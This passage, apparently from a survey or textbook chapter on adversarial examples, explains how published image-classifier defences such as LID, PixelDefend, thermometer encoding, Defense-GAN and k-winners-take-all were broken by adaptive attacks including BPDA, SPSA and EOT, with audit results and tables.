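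The slope also contains no information about pictures outside the current k nearest neighbours. With k = 20 and a minibatch of 100, it leaves out 80 of the normal pictures, even if moving towards one of them would lower the score far more. Athalye and colleagues' main point is that the best direction relative to the current neighbours is a poor guide to the best set of neighbours. When they penalised a high LID in a gradient attack, the resulting pictures either kept their correct label or still triggered the detector. The search would have stalled this way even if adversarial examples with a low LID were common, so its failure was not evidence that they were rare.

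### High-confidence examples made without the detector

Athalye and colleagues dropped the LID term rather than trying to repair it, and made high-confidence adversarial examples on the undefended classifier, keeping the ℓ∞ change small. They then ran these examples through two detectors, one that Ma's group had trained on Carlini–Wagner examples and one that they had trained themselves on FGSM examples.

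With perturbations of at most ε = 0.015, about 4 of 256 levels, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector flagged 3% of the adversarial images and 2% of the unmodified test images, so it was almost useless against this attack.

The same paper's summary table gives a different result for LID, 5% accuracy at ε = 0.031, without explaining the difference. The difference may arise because the table counts a detected attack as a success for the defence. If 98% of the pictures fool the classifier and 97% of those pass the detector, about 95% fool both, which leaves 5%. The two budgets would not conflict, because changes within 0.015 are also within 0.031.

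This attack was oblivious, meaning the attacker did not target the detector. Changing the attack's confidence, which the published code from Ma (2018), in *lid adversarial subspace detection*, sets to 0 by default, was enough to defeat it. Athalye and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic because it assumes such an ignorant attacker, so failing in it is worse for a detector than failing against an attack designed to beat it.

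A rough calculation at the softmax layer, where LID best separated adversarial pictures from normal ones, suggests why confidence matters. Suppose the network gives every normal picture a value near 1 for its own label and near 0 for the other nine. An adversarial example just past the decision boundary gets about 0.5 for each of two labels, so its distance is about 0.71 from every normal picture with either label and about 1.22 from the rest. A minibatch of 100 contains about 20 pictures with either label, so all 20 nearest neighbours are at nearly the same distance, and the LID estimate is very high.

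If the attacker uses κ = 10, the wrong label's logit leads the next one by at least 10, so softmax gives it at least 22,000 times as much weight. The output is then near 1 for the wrong label, as it would be for a normal picture that really has that label. About ten neighbours are very close and the other ten are about 1.41 away. If the close ones are at 0.01, the LID estimate is about 0.4, much the same as for a normal picture.

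This can't be the whole explanation. The detector also uses 25 other layers, and real outputs are less tidy. The 50-step version of BIM also continues well past the boundary, yet the detector recognised its examples well even when trained only on FGM. Only some strong attacks change the LID scores in a way the detector can recognise.

### Retraining on stronger examples

A defender might respond by training the detector on high-confidence examples. Lu, Chen and Yu tested this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018), using the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Ma's group had released. They chose 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and made adversarial examples with the confidence parameter κ between 0 and 40.

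Besides the Carlini–Wagner attack, they used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. For each attack and each κ, they trained a separate detector on examples of exactly that kind. A real defender would rarely know so much about the attacker's settings. The percentages of adversarial examples that these detectors caught were:

| κ | Carlini–Wagner, MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | EAD, MNIST | EAD, CIFAR-10 |
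|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.56 | 89.17 | 60.38 | 42.92 |
| 10 | 53.83 | 65.35 | 53.52 | 60.38 |
| 20 | 36.79 | 43.18 | 36.49 | 46.87 |
| 30 | 31.45 | 43.31 | 35.28 | 44.33 |
| 40 | 48.89 | 40.38 | 45.56 | 41.27 |

The EAD columns show results for the version that selects examples by the combined ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalty. The other version gave similar results, except that the CIFAR-10 detector caught 64.71% of its examples at κ = 0.

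On CIFAR-10, the detection rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 89% to 40% as κ increased, and the AUC fell from 99.05% to 82.87%. The lower AUC is still far better than chance, so LID helps to detect high-confidence examples when the detector has been trained on them. Retraining may therefore recover some of the performance lost in the test by Athalye's group, where the detection rate was only 3%. But the two results are hard to compare because the attacks differ and Lu and colleagues do not report how many clean images their detectors flagged.

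The CIFAR-10 detector also did poorly on low-confidence examples. In the version shown, it caught fewer than half of the EAD examples at κ = 0, which lie near the decision boundary. The MNIST results need some caution because the two groups' set-ups must have differed in some way. Lu and colleagues measured an AUC of 89.19% for the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 0, ten points below the figure Ma's group had published.

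Lu and colleagues also trained detectors on all five values of κ at once, which gave them five times as many adversarial examples. To their surprise, detection got worse. Every detector caught fewer than 45% of the examples at every κ, and the detection rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0 fell from 89.17% to 44.58%. A likely reason is that logistic regression gives each layer's LID a single weight. If low-confidence examples have an unusually high LID at some layer and high-confidence ones do not, a single weight for that layer cannot suit both.

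Another experiment used adversarial examples made on a different network against the target, so the attacker needed no access to the target's weights. On MNIST, with the EAD attack at κ = 40, the target classified only 1.81% of the images correctly and the detector caught 31.25%. About 68% fooled the classifier and got past the detector.

On CIFAR-10, the low detection rates overstate the attacks' success. The detector caught 1.01% of the transferred Carlini–Wagner examples at κ = 0, but the target classified 96.30% of the examples correctly, so most of those the detector missed were harmless. With EAD at κ = 40, the most successful of these attacks, about 19% of the pictures fooled both the classifier and the detector.

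Ma and colleagues answered both critiques by testing networks trained with batch normalisation. Raising EAD's confidence parameter κ from 0 to 40 barely changed the AUC, which went from 98.85% to 98.82%. The detector detected 96.48% of Carlini–Wagner examples at κ = 40, whereas Lu's group had measured 40.38% on the older network. Ma then added batch normalisation to the public code in September 2018.

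The reply shows that the weakness to high-confidence examples depends partly on how the defender trains the classifier. This also counts against the broader theory, because it suggests that a high LID is less a property of adversarial examples than of certain networks and attacks. Athalye and colleagues argue that a changed defence needs to be tested against a new adaptive attack, and the slide with the new results does not include one.

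### A joint attack on likelihood detection

The attack by Ma's group added the detector's score to the attacker's objective. The same approach can work well if the score has a useful slope, as Uesato and colleagues showed with the detector based on PixelCNN. They used PGD to

minimise J(x′) + λ · ℓ(x′), keeping every pixel value within 8 levels of the original.

J is the logit of the true label minus the highest other logit, so it is negative when the network misclassifies the picture. The second term, ℓ, is the negative logarithm of the probability that PixelCNN assigns to the picture, so lowering it makes the picture more probable. The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

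The joint attack cut detection from 99.7% to 0% at the same 1% false-alarm rate. The new adversarial examples were more probable under PixelCNN than the original photographs.

The search for a low LID stalled because the set of neighbours kept changing. PixelCNN's probability depends on every pixel, and in this test its gradient stayed useful throughout the search. For this detector, training PixelCNN and the classifier separately was not much of an obstacle to fooling both, although Song and colleagues had argued that it would be.

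A detector could also flag pictures with unusually high probability. But the attacker controls the probability, and could aim for the average of normal test pictures instead of the highest possible value. Uesato and colleagues did not test this variant, but it should be easier than what they achieved because the target probability is less extreme.

The result also undermines the hypothesis behind PixelDefend. Song and colleagues had found that adversarial examples were improbable, but the attacks they used were not designed to make them probable. Probable adversarial examples exist within the same perturbation limit. This is a particular problem for adaptive PixelDefend, which does not purify images that are probable enough.

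### Treating the purifier as the identity

Ordinary PixelDefend changes even images that are already probable, so an attacker needs an image that is still misclassified after purification. Song and colleagues tried to find such images by computing gradients through the whole purifier, but the gradients vanished. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

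Let g be the purifier and f the classifier's loss, so the loss of the defended system is f(g(x)). The chain rule splits its gradient into two factors:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇f(g(x))

The factor on the right is the classifier's gradient at the purified picture, which backpropagation supplies easily. The other factor, J_g, is a matrix containing the slope of every purified value with respect to every input value. This matrix was the one that caused the trouble. But a useful purifier has to return a picture that resembles its input, so g(x) ≈ x. If g(x) were exactly x, then J_g would be the identity matrix, and multiplying by it would change nothing. Athalye and colleagues therefore leave the matrix out:

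∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(g(x))

In practice the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Run the real purifier on the current picture x′.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at the purified picture.
3. Use that gradient to change x′ itself, not the purified copy.
4. Move any pixel value that is outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value.

In the one-pixel example, the attacker rounds 0.525 down to 0.52, finds that the classifier's slope there is 1, and applies that slope to the original pixel as if there were no rounding. One full step lowers the pixel to 0.494, which rounds to 0.49, a value the classifier mislabels.

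The example also shows that g(x) ≈ x does not strictly justify the approximation. Rounding stays within 0.01 of the identity, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. The attacker needs the average slope over a longer distance, which the identity approximates well. Individual steps can point in a slightly wrong direction, so BPDA often takes more of them than an ordinary gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. At the speed Song's group reported, purification for 1,000 steps would take less than five minutes per picture.

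The attacker must run the real purifier in step 1. If the attacker replaces it with the identity there too, the gradient comes from the unpurified picture, and the attack becomes an oblivious attack on the classifier, which Athalye and colleagues found completely ineffective against PixelDefend. With the real purifier, each update uses the gradient at the picture the classifier will receive, so the attacker can correct for whatever the purifier has just undone. BPDA also works more generally, for any step inside a network that is hard to differentiate. The attacker runs the step normally in the forward direction and uses the slope of a similar smooth function in the backward direction.

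BPDA would fail against a purifier that actually removed perturbations. PixelDefend can change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, while the attacker can change it by only 8, so in principle PixelDefend could map every image the attacker could make from a given original to the same output. The purifier's average slope over those images would then be zero, and following the classifier's gradient would not help the attacker.

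On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, the attack reduced the defended system's accuracy to 9%. Song and colleagues had reported 46% for PixelDefend on a normally trained ResNet. Without the purifier, the classifier was 95% accurate on clean test images.

The PixelDefend paper reported a higher accuracy under attack, 70%, for adaptive PixelDefend on a classifier adversarially trained with FGSM. Athalye and colleagues instead added PixelDefend to a classifier trained with the stronger PGD-based method of Mądry and colleagues, and found that it made the classifier no more robust. They did not test the 70% system directly, but there is little reason to trust its score when PixelDefend did not help a much stronger classifier.

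Song and colleagues gave three reasons to expect attacks to fail, but none of them protected the system. BPDA doesn't backpropagate through the purifier, so gradients can't vanish there. It doesn't try to raise PixelCNN's probability either, so it doesn't matter that this probability is hard to optimise. The attacker only has to make the classifier misclassify whatever the purifier returns.

### Measuring slopes with random steps

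Uesato and colleagues attacked PixelDefend without using its gradients at all. Their method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), treats the purifier and classifier as a single function F that returns a loss for any picture. To estimate the slope of F at x, the attacker draws a vector v with one entry per pixel value, each +1 or −1 at random, and computes

estimate = v · ( F(x + δv) − F(x − δv) ) / (2δ)

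This takes only two evaluations of F, one with every value shifted by δ in the direction given by v and one with every value shifted the opposite way. Although the method changes all the pixel values at once, it can still estimate each slope separately. If F is linear with slopes w₁, w₂, and so on, the fraction equals the sum of all the products wⱼvⱼ. Multiplying by vᵢ gives wᵢ plus terms of the form wⱼvⱼvᵢ with j ≠ i. These terms are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average out over many random vectors, leaving wᵢ.

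Many vectors are necessary because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If all the slopes are about the same size, the unwanted terms in a single estimate typically add up to 55 times the slope. Uesato and colleagues averaged 8,192 estimates for each step, which divides that error by about 90 and makes it smaller than the slope. They used δ = 0.01 and up to 100 steps, and passed the averaged slopes to Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each value. Many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps.

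Because δ is a finite distance, SPSA can measure a slope where the exact gradient is zero or meaningless, as in the rounding example. It works on any system that the attacker can run repeatedly, but it needs a lot of computing time. With 8,192 pairs per step and 100 steps, attacking one picture can require over 1.6 million purifications, which could take more than five days at the greedy purifier's reported speed.

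Uesato and colleagues therefore attacked a faster version that purifies a picture by following PixelCNN's gradient. This version was still so slow that they tested only 100 pictures, compared with 1,000 for the other defences. With perturbations of up to 8 levels, accuracy fell from 75% under the oblivious FGSM attack to 10% under SPSA.

With a sample of 100, the 10% accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small next to a fall of 65 points. The true accuracy could be even lower. Uesato and colleagues point out that the heavy computation purification requires can itself hide errors, because a longer search might find more of them.

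A check on an adversarially trained classifier showed that SPSA does not reduce every model's accuracy to near zero. The classifier kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, slightly more than the 47% it kept under a gradient attack. Only 0.2% of pictures were misclassified under SPSA but not under PGD. SPSA thus found very few errors that PGD had missed in this model, which has useful gradients, but many that the original tests had missed in PixelDefend.

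### How closely the attacked systems matched the original

Neither group attacked the exact system that Song and colleagues had tested. The differences were:

| | Song and colleagues | Athalye and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability model | PixelCNN with 256 separate levels | PixelCNN++, converted to 256 separate levels | PixelCNN with smooth curves, as in PixelCNN++ |
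| Attack on the defended system | BIM through the unrolled purifier | BPDA | SPSA |
| Accuracy under oblivious attack, 8 levels | 46% | not given | 75% |
| Accuracy under the new attack, 8 levels | not applicable | 9% | 10% |

PixelCNN++ is a later version of PixelCNN that models pixel values with a smooth curve. Athalye and colleagues used it because a trained copy was available, and they converted its output back into probabilities for 256 separate levels. This is a small change, and Song and colleagues cite the PixelCNN++ work when they introduce their model.

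Uesato and colleagues attacked a version that differs more from the original, because it replaces PixelDefend's defining greedy procedure with gradient-based purification. They acknowledge that exact values may depend on the implementation. Smoother probabilities might have made their purifier easier to attack, although this would help SPSA less than other methods because SPSA does not use gradients. Their version was not simply a poor copy, since it did better than the original against oblivious attacks.

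The two groups used different purifiers and searched in different ways, and Uesato and colleagues report that the other paper appeared while they were finishing theirs. Both results would be explained if purifying a picture towards images to which PixelCNN assigns high probability leaves most adversarial examples in place. A defender could still argue that the original PixelDefend would have kept more than 9% or 10% accuracy, but that argument requires a separate flaw in each study. The BPDA result might reflect some feature of one group's purifier that happened to suit an attack based on the identity, and the SPSA result might reflect the switch to gradient-based purification.

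The similarity between the 9% and 10% figures is less informative, because the attacks ran on different classifiers and each figure is only an upper limit on the robustness of the system tested.

The attacks' use of approximate gradients doesn't weaken the evidence either. BPDA's gradient is inexact and SPSA's is noisy, but these errors affect only where the search goes. The attacker checks each candidate by running the complete defence on it. If the final label is wrong and the change is within the budget, the image is an adversarial example however the attacker found it.

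Athalye and colleagues thank Yang Song of the PixelDefend team, and Xingjun Ma and Bo Li from the LID paper, for discussing the defences with them. They report no objection from Song to the PixelDefend result. In the slides for his conference talk on the attacks, Carlini (2018) acknowledged that his group might have got it wrong. He said they had first reproduced the original claims against the weaker attacks and had shown their results to the researchers behind the defences, and he linked to the code so that others could check.

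## Audits of many published defences

Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences in 2018, including LID and PixelDefend. Carlini and Wagner had already attacked ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), and another audit in 2020 covered thirteen more defences. The three audits cover 32 defences in total, which gives some idea of whether LID and PixelDefend were unusual.

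### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed ways to detect adversarial examples, which contained ten methods. Some of the methods train a second neural network to spot adversarial pictures. Others look for odd statistics in the pixels or in the network's internal values, or check how much the output changes under blurring or randomness. Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

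- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that the detector exists and attacks the classifier alone, so the attack is oblivious.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the weights of both the classifier and the detector, and designs an attack against the pair.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and training method but not its weights. This attacker trains a copy on separate data, attacks the copy and hopes that the same pictures fool the original.

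Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. With perfect knowledge, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten. Measured by the average ℓ2 distance between the original and adversarial images, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

A typical detector, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, retrains the classifier with an extra label for adversarial pictures. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of adversarial examples made without knowledge of the detector. But when Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack on the retrained network, it succeeded on every picture, and the average distance from the original pictures rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Hiding the weights hardly helped, because examples made on a copy of the network fooled the original 98% of the time.

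A dataset can also mislead the designer of a defence. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tried to detect adversarial pictures with principal component analysis, which rewrites a picture as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training pictures. In adversarial digits, the last patterns had unusual weights. Carlini and Wagner found that these patterns lie almost entirely on the border of the picture, where MNIST pixels are nearly always zero and where existing attacks often changed them. An attacker can therefore evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and normal pictures.

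### Kernel density in detail

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from much the same idea as the LID detector, namely that adversarial pictures lie off the thin surface that normal pictures occupy. They estimated how densely normal pictures fill the region around the input. Suppose the network gives picture x the label t. The detector takes φ(x), the activations at the last hidden layer, and compares them with those of the training pictures that really have label t:

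K(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

Here n is the number of training pictures with label t, the sum runs over all of them, and σ controls how fast a picture's contribution falls with distance. A training picture at distance σ contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one at 2σ contributes 0.018. If the network classifies a picture as a cat but its activations are far from those of the training pictures of cats, K is low and the detector flags the picture.

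Feinman and colleagues combined this density with a second score, dropout uncertainty. They ran the network 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off and measured how much the output varied. Logistic regression on the two scores gave AUCs of 85% to 93%.

In one of their own experiments, they tracked the density of a few MNIST digits while BIM was running. The density under the true label fell while the density under the wrong label rose, and the two usually crossed at about the moment the predicted label changed. This suggested a weakness, because an attack on the classifier alone was already raising the score that the detector checks.

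Carlini and Wagner's general recipe for evading a detector is to write a smooth function that is small only when the picture fools the classifier and the detector accepts it, and then to minimise that function with a strong iterative attack. Applied to kernel density, the recipe gives

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + max( −ln K(x′) − τ, 0 ) )

where ℓ is the logit loss from their original attack. The last term falls to zero once the density is as high as that of an ordinary picture, with τ setting the level, so the attacker does not waste effort on raising it further. The logarithm matters. A training picture at distance 5σ contributes about 10⁻¹¹ to K, which leaves almost no slope to follow, but the negative logarithm of that number is 25 and falls steadily as the distance shrinks. K is easier to attack than LID, because it includes every training picture with the label and so does not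 jump when one neighbour replaces another.

Kernel density was one of the better detectors on MNIST, where evading it took noticeably larger changes. It was completely ineffective on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner left open why the results differed.

Carlini and Wagner considered dropout uncertainty the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken. To evade it, they sampled several fixed versions of the random network and minimised the sum of those versions' losses, so that one picture fooled all of them. This worked 98% of the time, but the average distance from the original picture rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10, where the changes were still imperceptible.

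### Combining weak defences

If each defence makes the attacker's job slightly harder, several together might make it much harder. He, Wei and colleagues tested this idea on three combinations of defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, using about 100 pictures from each dataset.

Feature squeezing, by Weilin Xu and colleagues, runs the classifier on the original picture, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a copy smoothed with a median filter. It flags the picture if the outputs differ too much. The two changes are meant to complement each other, since reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Xu and colleagues reported 99.74% detection accuracy against oblivious FGSM and JSMA attacks. The adaptive attacks by He's group succeeded on every picture, at these average ℓ2 distances:

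| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour reduction alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, attacks on the combination needed 23% more distortion than attacks on colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 they seemed to need less, which is odd because an image that passes the combined check must get nearly the same output on its colour-reduced copy, so it should usually fool the classifier there too. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed adversarial examples closer to the original images. Like accuracy under attack, average distortion can overstate a defence's strength but not understate it.

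The second combination, by Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné, adds specialist classifiers to a general one. Each specialist handles only some of the labels, and Abbasi and Gagné expected that no attacker could fool all of the classifiers at once with high confidence. Warren He and colleagues did so on every MNIST picture they tried. The average distance between the original and altered pictures was 3.87, compared with 3.65 for similarly confident examples against a single classifier.

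The third combination joined three detectors whose designers had never meant them to work together. These were the kernel density detector and two that use neural networks, one by Zhitao Gong and colleagues and one by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues. The combined system rejected a picture if any of the three flagged it. He and colleagues attacked it with a construction from the 2017 audit that treats "adversarial" as an eleventh label, with the logit

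(D(x) + 1) · (the highest ordinary logit)

where D(x) is the highest of the three detector scores and is positive when any detector flags the picture. The eleventh label then wins exactly when the system would reject the picture, provided the highest ordinary logit is positive. An ordinary attack that aims for one of the other ten labels therefore has to get past all three detectors as well. The average distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, still too small to see.

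The detectors often missed the same pictures. Of the pictures that He and colleagues built to evade Gong's detector, 96% also evaded the kernel density detector, as did 92% of those built to evade Metzen's. Pictures built to evade Gong's or Metzen's detector evaded the other about half as often, but a single search against all three detectors still found pictures that none of them flagged.

### Nine defences from one conference

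Athalye and colleagues audited every paper accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This excluded two defences with certificates and one that claimed only black-box security. They included LID, although its designers had not proposed it as a defence. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

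| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under the audit's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2 per pixel) | 0% |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
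| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2 per pixel) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The rows are not a league table. MNIST is much easier to defend than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet is much harder.

### Thermometer encoding

Jacob Buckman and colleagues designed thermometer encoding to break up neural networks' near-linear behaviour, which Goodfellow's group had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value is above k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the value usually leaves the code unchanged, but moving from 0.69 to 0.72 crosses the 0.7 threshold and changes the seventh entry from 0 to 1.

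The code has no useful slope, for the same reason that the rounded pixel in the first section has none, so Buckman and colleagues built their own attack on the encoded values. Accuracy under that attack was 50% at ε = 0.031 without adversarial training and 80% with it.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which they also used against PixelDefend. They ran the true encoding in the forward pass, but in the backward pass they treated each entry as growing linearly with the colour value above that entry's threshold. Without adversarial training, the defence's accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, no better than an ordinary classifier's.

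When the network used both the encoding and adversarial training, a stronger attack cut its accuracy from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Buckman and colleagues had trained the network on examples from their own, weaker attack, so it did not become robust to stronger ones. Their original results already suggested that this attack was weak. Adversarial examples made on a different network had cut accuracy to 67%, lower than the 80% under their own attack, although an attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who cannot.

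### Randomness and expectation over transformation

Cihang Xie and colleagues resized each picture to a random size and padded it with zeros at a random position before classifying it. The original picture is 299 pixels wide, the resized one is between 299 and 330, and the padded one is always 331. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The attacker knows their distribution but not which combination the defence will draw next.

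Xie and colleagues tried an attack that had to work on a small, fixed set of patterns. The classifier still correctly labelled 32.8% of the pictures it had originally got right. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the first attack fell short because it overfitted to the fixed set and failed on other patterns.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids this. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method for physical objects that had to fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The attacker optimises the average loss over all random transformations t, and the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

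∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

At each step, the attacker draws a few new transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results. The attacker doesn't need to go through all 12,528 patterns, because the error in the average depends mainly on the number of draws and on how much the gradients vary.

With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the same picture wrong in all ten draws, so lucky draws do not explain the result. The attack also made the network output a randomly chosen target label every time.

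Stochastic activation pruning randomly drops some of a network's activations. Its designers had tested it only against a single gradient step computed from one random draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step reduced accuracy to 0%. Athalye and colleagues also attacked the input transformations, which include JPEG compression and rebuilding an image from patches of clean images, combining EOT with BPDA where a transformation was both random and hard to differentiate. The designers had reported over 60% accuracy for the strongest version, and the audit reduced it to 0%.

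### Defense-GAN and pictures on the manifold

Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues, purifies pictures much as PixelDefend does. Its generator, G, is a network that turns a short list of random numbers, z, into a realistic digit. To classify a picture x, the defence searches for the z whose digit G(z) is closest to x and classifies that digit. The generator's manifold is the set of all digits G can produce.

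The designers attacked it through an unrolled version of the search, with no limit on distance. The attack caused errors on 30% of pictures for the weakest model and under 5% for the strongest. These low rates suggest that the attack got stuck, as it did when LID's designers tested their own defence.

Athalye and colleagues searched the manifold itself for adversarial examples:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

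The attacker changes the generator's input z instead of the pixels, so every candidate is a picture that the generator G can produce. The gradient passes through G only once and does not vanish. The search succeeded on every digit, with an average ℓ2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. A perfect purifier would return these pictures unchanged, and the classifier would misclassify them.

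The real Defense-GAN purifies images imperfectly because its search for z stops short of the best answer. It therefore shifts even images that were already on the manifold, which often undid the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA and fooled the defence on 45% of digits, leaving 55% accuracy. The successful examples had ℓ2 distances of up to about 4, equivalent to moving every pixel by a seventh of its range.

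The 55% is therefore weak evidence for the idea behind Defense-GAN. The protection came from errors in the search, and a better search would have made the system behave more like the perfect purifier, which gave no protection.

### Why adversarial training survived

The audit's attacks could not push accuracy below the claimed level for either form of adversarial training. The version by Mądry's group kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. At test time it is an ordinary network with different weights. It has no rounding, randomness or long purification loop to spoil the gradients. Attacks on it succeed on about half the pictures, which suggests that the search works and that the other half are harder to attack. The method also depends on a good attack during training. For this kind of network, PGD finds inputs close to the worst an attacker could use, and the network learns from them.

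Mądry's group had also run every check for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues list. Taesik Na and colleagues' claim for cascade adversarial training held up because they had used a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015. The audit measured 15%. The defence was weak, since ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy at that budget.

Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training was difficult to use on ImageNet and that training on ℓ∞ changes gives limited protection against other kinds. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but notes that it scales poorly to larger models, does not carry over to other threat models and reduces accuracy on clean images.

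### Thirteen defences whose designers had mostly tried adaptive attacks

The obvious lesson from the first two audits was that designers should attack their own defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

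Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. They report every defence they selected, so they did not drop any that proved hard to break. They circumvented all thirteen, reducing each defence's accuracy to substantially below the published claim.

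At least two of the thirteen papers contained no adaptive test. One of these, which trains an ensemble in the style of error-correcting codes, claimed nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common labels, no classifier can be right about such images more than about 10% of the time, so the paper's attack must have failed. Tramèr and colleagues cut the defence's accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from a claimed 57% to 5%.

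Most of the other designers had tried an adaptive attack, but they often reused one that had beaten an earlier defence, with little thought about what the new defence required. The audit's attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own and used only well-known tools. For example, one defence trains the network with an unusual loss that pulls its output towards a fixed target vector for each label. Standard attacks use cross-entropy, which suits a different kind of network. An attack based on the distance to the target vectors cut accuracy to under 0.5%.

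### k-winners-take-all

Chang Xiao and colleagues deliberately built a network with useless gradients. In each layer, their k-winners-take-all function keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which activations are kept, which makes the output jump. They claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 with adversarial training, and 13.1% without it.

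Their tests had several gaps:

- The gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts.
- Some of the attacks minimise ℓ2 distance, so they should have done much worse than the others under an ℓ∞ budget. The accuracies were often within a few points of each other, which suggests that the ℓ∞ attacks were not working properly.
- The only black-box attacks used examples from a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues note that such attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% or lower.

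Xiao and colleagues had not tried attacks that query the defended model, probably because they assumed that gradient attacks are always stronger. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss jump up and down without much progress. They then plotted the loss close to a clean picture and found that it was flat over very short distances and jumped at the edges of these flat stretches, even for changes of less than 0.1%. As with the rounded pixel, the gradient can't be used to predict the next jump.

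They smoothed the jumps by estimating the average slope from 20,000 random perturbations of the picture at each step, much as EOT averages over a defence's randomness. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack used up to two million perturbed copies per picture, which takes a lot of computation but is well within the threat model.

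The second result is worse than it first seems, because the same network would have been far more robust if it had been adversarially trained with ordinary activations. As with thermometer encoding, useless gradients weakened the attack used in training, which made the training less effective.

### The Odds are Odd

Kevin Roth and colleagues detect adversarial examples by adding noise. Their paper, *The Odds are Odd*, assumes that noise barely affects the logits of a normal picture but changes those of an adversarial one. Let the lead be the logit of the predicted label minus that of some other label. The detector computes

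drop = lead(x) − average of lead(x + noise)

and rejects the picture if the drop is too large for any of the other labels. Some invented numbers show why this works against standard attacks:

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Carlini–Wagner, just past the boundary | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
| PGD, far past the boundary | 40 | 25 | 15 |

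A threshold of 3 would catch both attacks, but for opposite reasons. The Carlini–Wagner image is so close to the boundary that noise pushes it back across. PGD raises the lead as far as it can, so its image has a larger lead than any normal image, and noise reduces that lead sharply.

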